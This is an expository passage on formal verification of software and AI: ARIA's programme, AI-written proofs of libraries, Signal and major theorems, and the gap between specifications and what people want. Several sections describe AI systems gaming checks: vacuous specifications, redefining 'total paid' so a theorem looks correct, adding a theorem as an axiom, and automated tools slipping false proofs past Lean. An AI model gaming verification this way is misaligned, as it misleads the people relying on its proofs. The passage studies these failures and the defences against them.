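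In late 2025 ARIA dropped the part of the programme that would have funded a dedicated machine-learning research team. In an interview published on 28 November (ARIA, 2025), the programme's director said such a team now seemed much less valuable than it had at the start. The last four or five frontier models had improved so quickly, the director said, that many of the capabilities the programme needed would probably arrive without its help.

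In May 2026 the programme narrowed its focus to tools for modelling and proof and their use in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also lists balancing an energy grid, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials as possible test cases. According to the page, if the programme succeeds, AI will be safe to use in fields where a person now has to supervise it as it works. ARIA is therefore betting against the strong conclusion that a person must always check a system while it operates.

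ARIA stopped the machine-learning work for reasons other than a failure of guaranteed safe AI, but its new focus favours problems where most of the surroundings are code that people wrote. World models are easiest to get right for these problems, though they have limits even in software. A program could send a series of harmless-looking requests to somebody else's database and trigger an unknown bug. To prove that this can't happen, a verifier would need an exact description of that database and, in principle, of every other system the program might contact.

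### Drones, bridges and DNA

Engineers and AI safety researchers debated these proposals in 2024. Critics first pointed out that no drone comes with a proof that it can't crash, and no DNA synthesiser with a proof that it can't produce anything harmful. Such proofs would be so valuable commercially that somebody would probably have produced one if it were feasible. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had formally verified parts of its onboard software but had no proof that it would land safely.

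Defenders replied that formal methods have been rare because proofs took so much work and testing was usually good enough. Testing stops being good enough when an attacker searches for the one case the testers missed, and AI is making both attacks and proofs easier. This is a fair explanation of why so little software has a proof, but it explains the lack of proofs about drones less well. Whether a drone crashes also depends on wind, birds and worn-out parts, and making proofs easier doesn't make those easier to predict.

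The critics' main objection was that no world model is accurate enough. Defenders answered that physicists already know the laws behind nearly everything in daily life, and that each branch of engineering has its own tested models. Critics pointed out that it is very hard to get usable predictions from those laws. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

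The defenders' best example was bridge design. Few of the world's roughly five million bridges collapse, although nobody simulates them atom by atom. Engineers follow design rules that have worked for many years. An AI system could design a bridge and attach a proof that the design obeys every rule, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer.

Critics replied that the rules work for engineers who want the bridge to stand, but a designer who wanted it to fall could look for a design that obeys every rule and still has a fatal weakness. This reply is strong because the evidence for the rules comes from bridges that honest people built, and the proofs are supposed to protect against dishonest designers. A proof of compliance would still catch careless mistakes and ordinary cheating, but it can't fix flaws in the rules.

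The two sides also discussed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in March 2024 after a container ship lost power and hit it. A proof about the ship's electrical system would depend on how detailed the model is. A circuit diagram, for instance, leaves out generator failures. Defenders accepted that nobody can rule out physical failures, and argued for proven limits on how likely they are and how much damage they do. This is closer to Dalrymple and colleagues' probabilities than to an absolute guarantee, and the probabilities have to come from experience.

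Hatfield-Dodds made a similar complaint about the whole scheme, saying that adding a world model has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit". He would rather researchers spent their time on threat modelling, which means working out directly what could go wrong and why. This slightly understates the scheme's value. Once the assumptions are written down, critics can challenge them one at a time, and the proof shows that nothing else within the model can go wrong. It is useful for the shop to know that its cap can fail only through double payments, duplicate accounts and two other listed causes.

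Hatfield-Dodds said that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He is probably right that nobody can do it soon, but Tegmark and Omohundro's own example is narrower. Their synthesiser only has to refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens, which requires a reliable comparison and hardware that nobody can bypass, but no model of the human body. The proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list.

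Critics also asked how a buyer would know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. The manufacturer might have changed a chip or added a backdoor. Identifying which model is answering over the internet is even harder. Tegmark and Omohundro's tamper-resistant hardware is meant to address this, but someone still has to inspect the factory and the finished chips, or trust an instrument to inspect them.

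### Properties that are hard to write down

Proving that a self-driving car's camera system recognises every pedestrian would require a mathematical definition of which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and nobody can give one. Even a modest colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256^1,800,000 possible arrangements. In practice, developers define the task through examples that people have labelled. A verifier can check that the network handles small changes to those examples, but this falls well short of proving that it recognises every pedestrian.

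Developers can avoid this by specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead of the camera. The rule "Always stay at least two metres from any person" is easy to state in terms of positions and speeds. But to prove that the car obeys it, the verifier needs a world model that includes how often the camera misses somebody and how people and other drivers move. No proof can succeed if the model allows other drivers to do anything, because a crash is then always possible. If the model assumes that they behave reasonably, the proof holds only while they do.

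One proposal is to have software work out the weakest assumptions under which the proof succeeds, and then watch for violations while the car is driving. If the proof assumes that the road isn't icy, a sensor can check for ice and slow the car down. Researchers have made this work only in simple cases. The refund shop could catch double payments the same way, by comparing its orders with the bank's confirmations and stopping the agent at the first repeat. That check doesn't need a person, although the agent may already have overpaid somebody by the time it stops.

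### Which limits could fall

More computing power, better algorithms and more suitable designs should keep extending what verifiers can prove about networks. NP-completeness does not prevent this, since it concerns the worst case, and the winning tool in the 2026 competition settled thousands of tasks despite it. Engineers can also manage rounding errors where they control the hardware. It is uncertain how far this progress will extend to language models. They are several thousand times larger than the largest network in the competition, and the properties that verifiers prove today, such as that a label stays the same under small changes to the input, are far simpler than "never misleads a customer". Human judgement does not make up for these limits either, because nobody can read a trillion parameters.

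Computing power has much less effect on the accuracy of a world model. A faster computer can run a more detailed simulation of the payment service, but the simulation can't show that the real service repeats orders. That takes observation, which an AI system could also carry out. It could collect the bank's records, design a trial, estimate the failure rate and revise the model, probably faster than the shop's staff. Like them, it could be misled by unrepresentative data, sudden changes and causes that nobody thought to measure.

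The exceptions are systems whose surroundings are small or artificial enough to describe completely, like the 8-bit adder that Krentsel and colleagues mention. Elsewhere the owner has to decide how much evidence is enough and what to do about the remaining risk. For the shop, a 0.5% chance of a double payment may be a minor expense. A clinic might refuse to run an AI-controlled drug pump at the same level of risk, even with an identical proof and evidence of the same quality.

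## How far has AI automated the writing of proofs?

Program code has a precise meaning that people designed, unlike a neural network's weights or the behaviour of an outside payment service. The main obstacle to proving things about code has been labour. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) calculates that the proof for the seL4 kernel is 23 times as long as the kernel's code. The proof took 20 person-years, or roughly four hours per line of code. At that rate, a shop with 100,000 lines of its own software would need about 230 person-years to verify it.

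Much of that labour went into details that a human reader would skip. If a program stores a value at position i of a list with n entries, the proof has to show that i is a valid position at that moment, which may depend on a dozen earlier steps. Software did some of this work before language models could. Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist and co-creator of cvc5, says in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that Amazon's production systems call the solver billions of times a day. But solvers handle only certain kinds of formula well. When a proof needed a new idea, such as the right statement to prove by induction, an expert usually had to supply it.

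### Propose, reject, retry

Language models can now supply many of those ideas, in a simple loop:

1. The model receives a formal statement and writes a candidate proof.
2. The proof checker goes through it and accepts it if every step follows the rules.
3. Otherwise the checker reports where the proof failed and what remained to be proved at that point.
4. The model revises the proof and tries again.

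Suppose a model tries to prove that the refund cap holds but covers only the case where the gate pays. The checker rejects the proof and reports that the total must also stay within 500 euros when the gate refuses. The model adds that a refusal leaves the total unchanged, and the checker accepts the proof. Kleppmann therefore considers proofs one of the best uses for language models, and he would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code.

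The loop also stops mistakes from building up over a long job, the problem behind Li and colleagues' spacing rule. If an AI system wrote proofs of 1,000 intermediate theorems in one go, each with a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all were correct would be 0.9^1000, which is less than one in 10^45. If the checker instead tests each proof separately and the model retries until it passes, each theorem takes 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 attempts on average, or about 1,100 attempts for all 1,000. Even with a 10% chance per attempt, the job would take only about 10,000 attempts.

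This calculation assumes that retries are independent and that every intermediate theorem is true and useful. If one is false, the model can't prove it however many times it tries, and the checker can't identify which theorem to try next. Planning was therefore a weak point for some time. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early account of proving theorems with the coding agent Claude Code, describes how the agent completed many complex steps on its own but needed the author to act as its "project manager" throughout.

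### Turning tests into theorems

The largest verification project so far began with existing tests. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, runs fuzz tests on many open-source libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checks whether it crashes. For example, if the refund shop used an open-source library to open customers' photos of broken goods, a fuzz test for that library would feed it many damaged image files.

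Fuzz tests find many bugs, but as Barrett points out, nobody can be sure when they have found the last one. The number of possible files smaller than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. A fuzzer that tried 10,000 files a second for ten years would test about three trillion, a number with 13 digits. Good fuzzers favour inputs that reach new parts of the code, which helps a lot, but they still try only a tiny fraction of the possible files.

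In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company, which develops the Claude models, describes how it worked with the verification firm Theorem to replace such tests with proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they turned the expected outcome of each fuzz test into a statement about the compiled program, roughly as follows:

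For every input b smaller than 64 MB, the program B, running on the modelled machine M, exits normally when given b.

B is the machine code that the processor executes, not the source code that programmers write. M is the world model, in this case a mathematical description of a RISC-V processor (an open processor design) and the parts of the Linux operating system that the program uses. Exiting normally means exiting without crashing, making a memory error or failing one of the program's internal checks. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's checker tested them against the statements.

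The project took a few weeks and produced proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. An entry point is a place where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. Each theorem shows that one program exits normally on a limited range of inputs, so it also settles Turing's question of whether the program halts on those inputs.

Reports differ on how much proof Claude wrote. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, puts it at 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions a billion. Even the lower figure is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, since an AI system may take a hundred lines where an expert would need ten, but nobody could have checked proofs this long by reading them.

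### How a failed proof finds a bug

Anthropic reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Trying to prove that a program meets its specification can reveal a bug because the claim is false if the program is faulty, so the proof gets stuck, often at the faulty line.

For example, a photo library might read a picture's width w and height h from the file, multiply them to find out how much memory it needs at one byte per pixel, and then copy the pixels into that memory. The proof has to show that the library never copies more bytes than it has reserved. If the program stores the product as a 32-bit number, the value wraps around to zero after 2^32 − 1. With w = 65,536 and h = 65,537, the true product is 2^32 + 65,536, but the program gets 65,536 and reserves far too little memory. An attacker could use the overflow to overwrite other data. Random tests may never try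 such a pair, but the proof can't be completed without showing that w × h is less than 2^32. The library can meet that condition by rejecting larger pictures.

Claude patched bugs it found during the project, and a proof that needed such a patch does not cover unpatched copies of the library. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, along with the specifications of targets it could not prove. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, but that matters less than usual for the published proofs, since anyone can run the checker on them.

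Developers can also use this method without aiming for a complete proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a Claude model formalise the code of a toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed bug fixes, including fixes for race conditions, where the result depends on which of two events happens first. The double refund, in which two requests pass the cap check together, is a race condition. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, consider the bugs real and the method excellent, but they add that such a run does not yet show whether the code is correct.

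### What the no-crash theorems leave out

The theorems rule out crashes but not wrong results. For example, the photo library could turn every picture upside down and still satisfy its theorem. The theorems also apply only to the chosen entry points, and only to programs that do one thing at a time within a fixed amount of memory.

The modelled machine also differs from most real ones. The programs in the project used musl, a fairly simple version of the standard C library, which supplies the basic functions that nearly every C program needs. Most people run these programs on x86 or ARM processors instead of RISC-V, and with glibc, a larger standard library. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge this.

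Leip's own project, by the security companies Zellic and V12, began in mid-September 2026 and aimed to close part of this gap. On 30 October, the team published a proof covering a Linux program's run on an x86 processor, from loading to exit. The team believes this is the first published proof of its kind for a program that uses glibc.

The function strcmp, which programs call to compare two pieces of text, shows how much harder x86 is. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, four of them jumps to another place in the code. The version that glibc picks for the team's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because it is heavily optimised for speed. A proof has to cover every path through those jumps. Before a simple C program reaches its first line, glibc on x86 typically runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V.

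The result still has a narrow scope. It doesn't rule out a crash while glibc is starting up, although it limits what the program can do before crashing. It assumes a specific processor, a system that never refuses requests for memory, and no interference from other programs. The team used frontier AI models under expert guidance to build the machine model, the vocabulary for stating properties and the first proofs in about six weeks.

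A proof about source code holds for the running program only if the compiler translated the code correctly, and compilers have many bugs. A proof about machine code takes extra work, but it doesn't depend on the compiler, and it needs only one model of the processor instead of a separate model for each programming language. Keles agrees that this shrinks the trusted base, but considers what is left "still huge", since the descriptions of the processor and of Linux also need checking.

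### Proving that Signal keeps secrets

A messaging app that never crashes can still leak every message. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, therefore went further and proved security properties of libsignal, the code that implements the encryption protocol of the messaging app Signal. The team, from Google DeepMind and Google, proved four main properties:

- **Handshake secrecy:** an eavesdropper cannot learn the key that two people agree on when they first make contact.
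- **Authentication:** each of them is really communicating with the other, not with an impostor.
- **Forward secrecy:** somebody who steals the current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after such a theft, the conversation becomes secure again once the two devices have exchanged fresh keys.

The system has three parts. An AI agent writes the specifications in Lean under human guidance. A formal description of AArch64, the ARM instruction set that most phones use, defines what the machine code does. A team of AI agents then searches for proofs without human help, and Lean accepts a proof only if it establishes the approved specification.

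The work includes two styles of security proof. Symbolic proofs assume that nobody can break the encryption without the key, and show that the protocol never reveals the key. Computational proofs model the attacker as a program with limited computing time, and usually show that breaking the protocol would be about as hard as solving a mathematical problem that experts believe is intractable. Computational proofs are more realistic, but they still depend on that belief being correct.

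Researchers had already proved properties of such protocols on paper or in models, but the code that people install might not follow the model. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of the processor.

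### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Mathematics provides a harder test of how well AI can manage a long proof. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. To translate the proof into Lean, somebody has to fill in every step that Wiles left to the reader and the theorems by other mathematicians that he relied on. In 2024, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard started a community project to do this, which people expected to take years.

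Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude finished formalizing the theorem's proof in 11 days. The formal proof builds on Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, and has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib itself. It uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Even if each had a 99.9% chance of being right on the first attempt, the chance of getting them all right without a checker would be about one in seven trillion.

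The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively, not because the individual proofs were too hard. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia University.

Prove2Me keeps a map of theorem statements, with arrows showing which depend on which. The map contains no loops, because a loop would make the argument circular. Agents use the map to choose what to prove next, so no agent has to remember the whole project, and dozens can work at once. The platform also stores statements and proofs in separate files, which lets Lean process them faster. Each statement has a plain-language description so that agents can find and reuse it. In effect, Prove2Me took over much of the human project manager's work.

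Claude still received some human mathematical input, which Anthropic describes as occasional high-level instructions from Peng, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon." Claude also had three other mathematicians' simplified version of Wiles's proof to follow. Lean accepted the finished proof, and a comparison program confirmed that its top-level theorem was the same as Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

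The work took about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem that Claude proved. At an assumed price of 25 dollars per million tokens, the output alone would cost 150,000 dollars, little more than a year's salary for one specialist. Smaller projects need far less. In another experiment, agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalise a theorem of Ivan Vinogradov. The theorem, which is related to Goldbach's conjecture, states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

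### Proofs that people had not found

Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem required no new proof, because Wiles had found one three decades earlier. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had no known proof to formalise. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Claude proved it in November 2026 with 17.4 million lines of Lean, which six proof checkers have accepted, though nobody could yet explain why the hypothesis is true.

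This also changes which programs people can certify. Mathematicians have long known how to restate the Riemann hypothesis as a test that every whole number must pass. One could therefore write a program that tests the numbers one by one and opens a safe if any fails. Before November 2026, nobody could have certified either this program or Pérez-Acle's Goldbach program, but people can now use the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to certify the first.

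Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus has also resolved long-standing open problems without human help, with a computer-checked proof for each, as Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* reports. The university contrasts such systems with informal ones, which write arguments in ordinary language that human experts must check. An informal system may be just as good at finding proofs, but the need for human checking limits how many results it can deliver.

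A proof can pass a proof checker even if its result is already known or is not the one somebody wanted. The mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released with its AI-written mathematics papers did not state the theorem the paper claimed. Catching these failures may not require a person, since software can search the literature and compare statements.

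### The work that people kept

People did different amounts of work in these projects, but in most of them they no longer wrote the proofs.

| Result | Proof and time | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 200,000 lines, 20 person-years | Everything, including the proof |
| 239 library entry points | At least 180 million lines, a few weeks | Choosing the targets and the property, and setting the limits of the machine model |
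| x86 program | About six weeks, including the machine model | Choosing the goals and assumptions, and expert guidance throughout |
| Signal | 6.5 million lines | Choosing the target and guiding the agent that wrote the specifications |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines, 11 days | The theorem, Wiles's proof, the platform and a few instructions |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17.4 million lines | The conjecture |

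Some of this work can be reused. Leip points out that a proof checker and a model of the processor only have to be built once, because the same ones serve every program. Each program needs its own statement of what is to be proved, but that statement is much shorter than the proof. The no-crash project reduced even that work by using one property, a normal exit, for all 239 entry points. Theorem's *lf-lean* extends the idea with generators that produce a specification for every task of a given type, so people don't have to write each one.

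This works best when many programs should have the same property. Every program should avoid crashing, for example, but the 500-euro cap is specific to this shop, and nobody could have derived it from the shop's code. Tolmach and Klaus find that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions.

The results mainly weaken the argument that human oversight is necessary because proofs take too much work. For ordinary code, the gaps in verification that exist only for that reason are shrinking fast, and AI rather than people is closing them. The refund shop could now reasonably hope for a proof of its payment software and of the library that opens its photos. It still couldn't get one for the language model that reads the complaints, because none of these projects verified a neural network.

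Automating proofs also removes a safeguard. When a proof took experts years, Keles argues, readers could assume that the researchers had not proved something trivial, because their reputations depended on it. Other experts reviewed the work and built on it, and still found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than those experts can review. Keles therefore wants every claim of formal verification to state which properties were proved and what the proof assumes.

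For Signal, humans need to read the 26,000 trusted lines. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read them in 130 hours, or a little over three working weeks, while the 6.5 million lines of proof would take about 18 years. Automation has made the human share of the reading 250 times smaller, but a mistake in the trusted lines could undermine everything that depends on them.

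## Who or what checks that the specification is right?

Suppose the owner of the refund shop tells an AI system that no customer should be able to get more than 500 euros out of the agent, and asks for a proof. The AI system writes the rule as "no payment is above 500 euros", builds a gate to refuse larger payments, and proves that none can get through. Lean accepts the proof. A customer then claims 499 euros for a broken lamp and files the same claim nine more times. The agent pays all ten claims, a total of 4,990 euros, because each payment complies with the rule.

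Researchers use the term "specification gap" for the difference between what a specification requires and what people wanted. Many of them expect most of the remaining human work in verification to concern this gap. A second proof checker would not have helped the shop, because the proof was correct.

### Objections from 1979 and 1988

People doubted what program proofs achieve long before AI wrote proofs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that program verification was "bound to fail". In their view, mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, explain it to each other, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work, and find mistakes along the way. This can take years. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found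 the flaw eleven years later.

A proof about a program gets no such attention, because it is long, dull and relevant only to that program. In the 1977 conference version of the paper, De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who gives a verifier a 300-line program and returns hours later to find the message "VERIFIED" and a 20,000-line proof. They also doubted that anyone could state simply what a real program should do, since real programs deal with human activity and must handle its exceptions and improvised rules.

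The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof is about a program as a mathematical object, but a running program is a physical process, so only experience can show that the real machine fits the description used in the proof. His objection therefore concerns the system description S and the world model E, while the complaint about messy human activity concerns the specification P.

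In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) reassesses the 1979 arguments against formal verification. Fully automatic verification looked out of reach at the time, but AI is quickly bringing it closer. Gavran accepts that trust in mathematics is partly social, but doesn't think this is a reason to give up on verifying programs. Gavran thinks two of the old objections still hold. The first is that nothing verifies the step from an informal requirement to a formal specification, although newer specification languages let people explore unusual cases interactively. The second is that reliable engineering also needs peer review, reuse of good designs and several layers of defence.

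DeMillo and Lipton, two of the three original critics, have not changed their minds. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they respond to OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 AI-written mathematics papers, 162 of them with proofs checked in Lean. They argue that a machine-checked proof nobody can read conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified, and no understanding. The lack of understanding is a real loss in mathematics, where people read proofs for their ideas, but it matters much less for a photo library, whose users only want it not to crash.

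Their point about definitions applies to software too. In the 1750s Leonhard Euler found that a solid with flat faces has V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a picture frame gives 0. Euler had in mind solids without holes or hollows, but no definition of "polyhedron" yet excluded the others, and mathematicians took about a hundred years to produce one that did. An AI system that translates a conjecture into Lean also has to choose definitions, and Lean will accept a valid proof even if those definitions cover the wrong objects.

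### Proofs that guarantee almost nothing

A vacuous proof is a valid proof of a statement so weak or misdirected that it guarantees nothing useful. Tolmach and Klaus reproduce an example from FaithformBench, a benchmark that tests how faithfully AI models translate mathematics into formal statements. A model received the deliberately wrong step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45, because 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x. The model's formal version added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in standard logic anything follows from an assumption that is never true, so the false step became provable.

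Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often similar problems occur in AI-written programs. They object that developers usually report a single figure for how much code was "verified", which hides three separate questions. They call these the surfaces on which verified code can fail:

- Surface A: does the verifier accept the proof?
- Surface B: is the proof tied to the specification?
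- Surface C: does the specification match the requirement?

Their examples use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list. A programmer can attach a postcondition, a statement about the result that the verifier must prove. Without one, Dafny still checks that the function finishes and never reads past the end of the list, but a function that always returns 0 passes. This is a failure on Surface B, and a correct definition of "largest" in a neighbouring file doesn't prevent it if nothing in the function refers to that definition.

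On Surface C, the postcondition refers to an incorrect definition. That definition might require only that the result be at least 0. The function could then return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still have a valid proof.

To test Surface B, Vempaty and colleagues wrote a small program that checks whether at least one postcondition mentions a definition from the specification file. The check takes less than a hundredth of a second. They applied it to an existing method in which a language model, here Claude Opus 4.7, writes each program in Dafny and software then translates it into Python. The model made ten attempts at each of 1,447 short programming problems from three collections.

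| Collection | Attempts | Accepted by the verifier | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs tied to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

Almost 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved nothing general about their results. Even so, 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed the basic tests. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way developers report verification, not the method itself. The model probably left out postconditions because the example in its instructions had none. The last column understates how many proofs were useful, because a postcondition can be meaningful without mentioning a separate specification.

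For Surface C, the researchers used their own system, VCG, in which seven AI agents plan a program, write its specification, write the code and prove it. VCG releases a component as verified only if it passes the Surface B check. The researchers used two collections of problems in the programming language Rust and ran hidden tests on the fully verified programs, meaning those in which every component had such a proof. On MBPP-Rust, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs failed (11.5%), and on a set of problems from VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.8%). Some of these failures may be due to faulty tests or to the translation from Dafny into Rust, so the figures are only a rough measure of how often a specification was wrong.

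The Post2Exe check turns a postcondition into a small program and tests whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) also passed this check and three related ones, including one of whether the specification makes the right assumptions about the input. Code can therefore be right while its specification is too weak to guarantee it.

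Vempaty and colleagues tested only one model, and the stronger ones Anthropic has since released may well write better specifications. All the checks ran automatically, but the ones for Surface C depended on tests and reference answers that came with the problems, and nobody has written these for the shop's refund policy.

### Bugs outside the proof

Even a good specification covers only part of what runs on a computer. Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. That theorem alone would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged, but lean-zip has proofs about the compression method too.

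In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes giving this code to a Claude agent. kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation, the only signs that the code was verified, in case they made the agent give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with more than 105 million test runs in all. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs elsewhere.

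One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte ZIP file could list the size of its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory. The ordinary unzip program first compares the listed size with the size of the file.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, and it calculated that sum as a 64-bit number. For n = 2^64 − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, which caused the same kind of overflow as the photo library example. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026.

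The runtime was part of the trusted base of lean-zip's proofs, meaning that they assumed it was correct. This fits Fetzer's objection well, because the theorems were about mathematical functions and the overflow happened in the runtime that executed them. But the case does not show a need for human judgement. An AI agent found the bug, engineers can repair it, and a proof about the compiled program, like those Anthropic produced for 123 libraries, would have had to cover the runtime code.

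Proof checkers have bugs too. DeMillo and Lipton recount what Terence Tao called the "summer of Lean soundness bugs" in 2026, when AI agents and other automated tools found ways to get false axioms and unchecked code past Lean's auditing commands. Lean's kernel, the core that checks proofs, accepted several invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about number sequences. Nanoda, a separate proof checker, also missed the errors because it shared some of the kernel's flaws.

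DeMillo and Lipton worry that one false theorem in a shared library could make every other statement provable. That would be serious, especially if AI systems get rewards for any proof that passes. But a kernel bug that let in such a theorem would be a fault in one small program, and once somebody fixed it, computers could recheck every existing proof. The checker examines only the proof, so DeMillo and Lipton also go too far when they claim that readers must trust the language model that wrote the argument.

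Keles concludes from such bugs that the definitions, the machine model and the proof checker need outside review, though the proofs themselves do not. A bug report describes one case, which anybody can run again, but a claim of formal verification covers every case, so a mistake in any of these parts can invalidate the whole claim. Keles also expects this review to get harder the closer software comes to its users, and compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define precisely what an engine should do, but there is no formula for a good seat. The refund shop has both kinds of software. The running total has an exact definition, but a considerate way of telling customers that their refund claim has failed does not.

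### Making sure that the right statement was proved

A reviewer can approve a good specification and still get a proof of something else. Suppose the shop asks for a proof that the total paid to each customer never exceeds 500 euros. An AI system could return a theorem with exactly that wording but define "total paid" elsewhere in the file as the amount of the latest payment. The theorem would look right, and Lean would accept the proof.

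Keles describes comparator, a tool for Lean, as becoming the standard way to validate a new Lean proof. It works with two files. The person who wants the proof supplies a challenge file, which contains the definitions and the theorem but no proof. The AI system supplies a solution file with the proof. Comparator then checks that:

1. the theorem, and every definition it depends on, is the same in both files;
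2. the proof uses only axioms from an approved list;
3. Lean's kernel accepts the proof.

The altered definition of "total paid" would fail the first check. Without the approved list of axioms, an AI system could add the theorem itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line.

The reviewer only has to read the challenge file, not the solution, however long it is. But if the challenge file contains the rule "no payment is above 500 euros", comparator will accept the proof, and the customer with the lamp will still get 4,990 euros. The reviewer therefore has much less to check, but still has to check that the rules in the challenge file are right.

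### Letting AI draft the specification

An AI system could also write the challenge file, using the shop's documents and code. The results that Tolmach and Klaus collected suggest that the risk of losing part of the meaning in translation, which Kleppmann considers manageable, is still large. When one agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean, 89.5% of its versions compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In a study of Verus, a verifier for Rust, AI-written specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected right ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

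Models can also describe the wrong system. Researchers asked Claude for a formal specification of how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping copies of data in agreement. Claude returned roughly the specification from the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across frontier models, such specifications scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

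Engineers can detect this kind of mistake without human judgement. They can run the formal model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. McCann did this with a random sequence of requests and found a bug. Tolmach and Klaus prefer to have software translate the code into a model by fixed rules, so that correcting a faulty rule corrects every translation that used it. Both methods work because the program and the model are precise. Neither method can check the program or the model against the owner's wishes, because those wishes are not precise.

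An AI system that infers a specification from the code alone will describe what the program does, including its mistakes. If the shop's gate limits each payment separately, the system will naturally infer that "no payment is above 500 euros". A second source of information helps. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that infers properties from a program's code and documentation, then writes tests that search for counterexamples. According to Anthropic, the agent's clues include comments, function names and the descriptions attached to functions. In the shop, such an agent might notice that the value of a function called "remaining allowance" stays at 500 euros after a payment, which contradicts the total limit that the name suggests.

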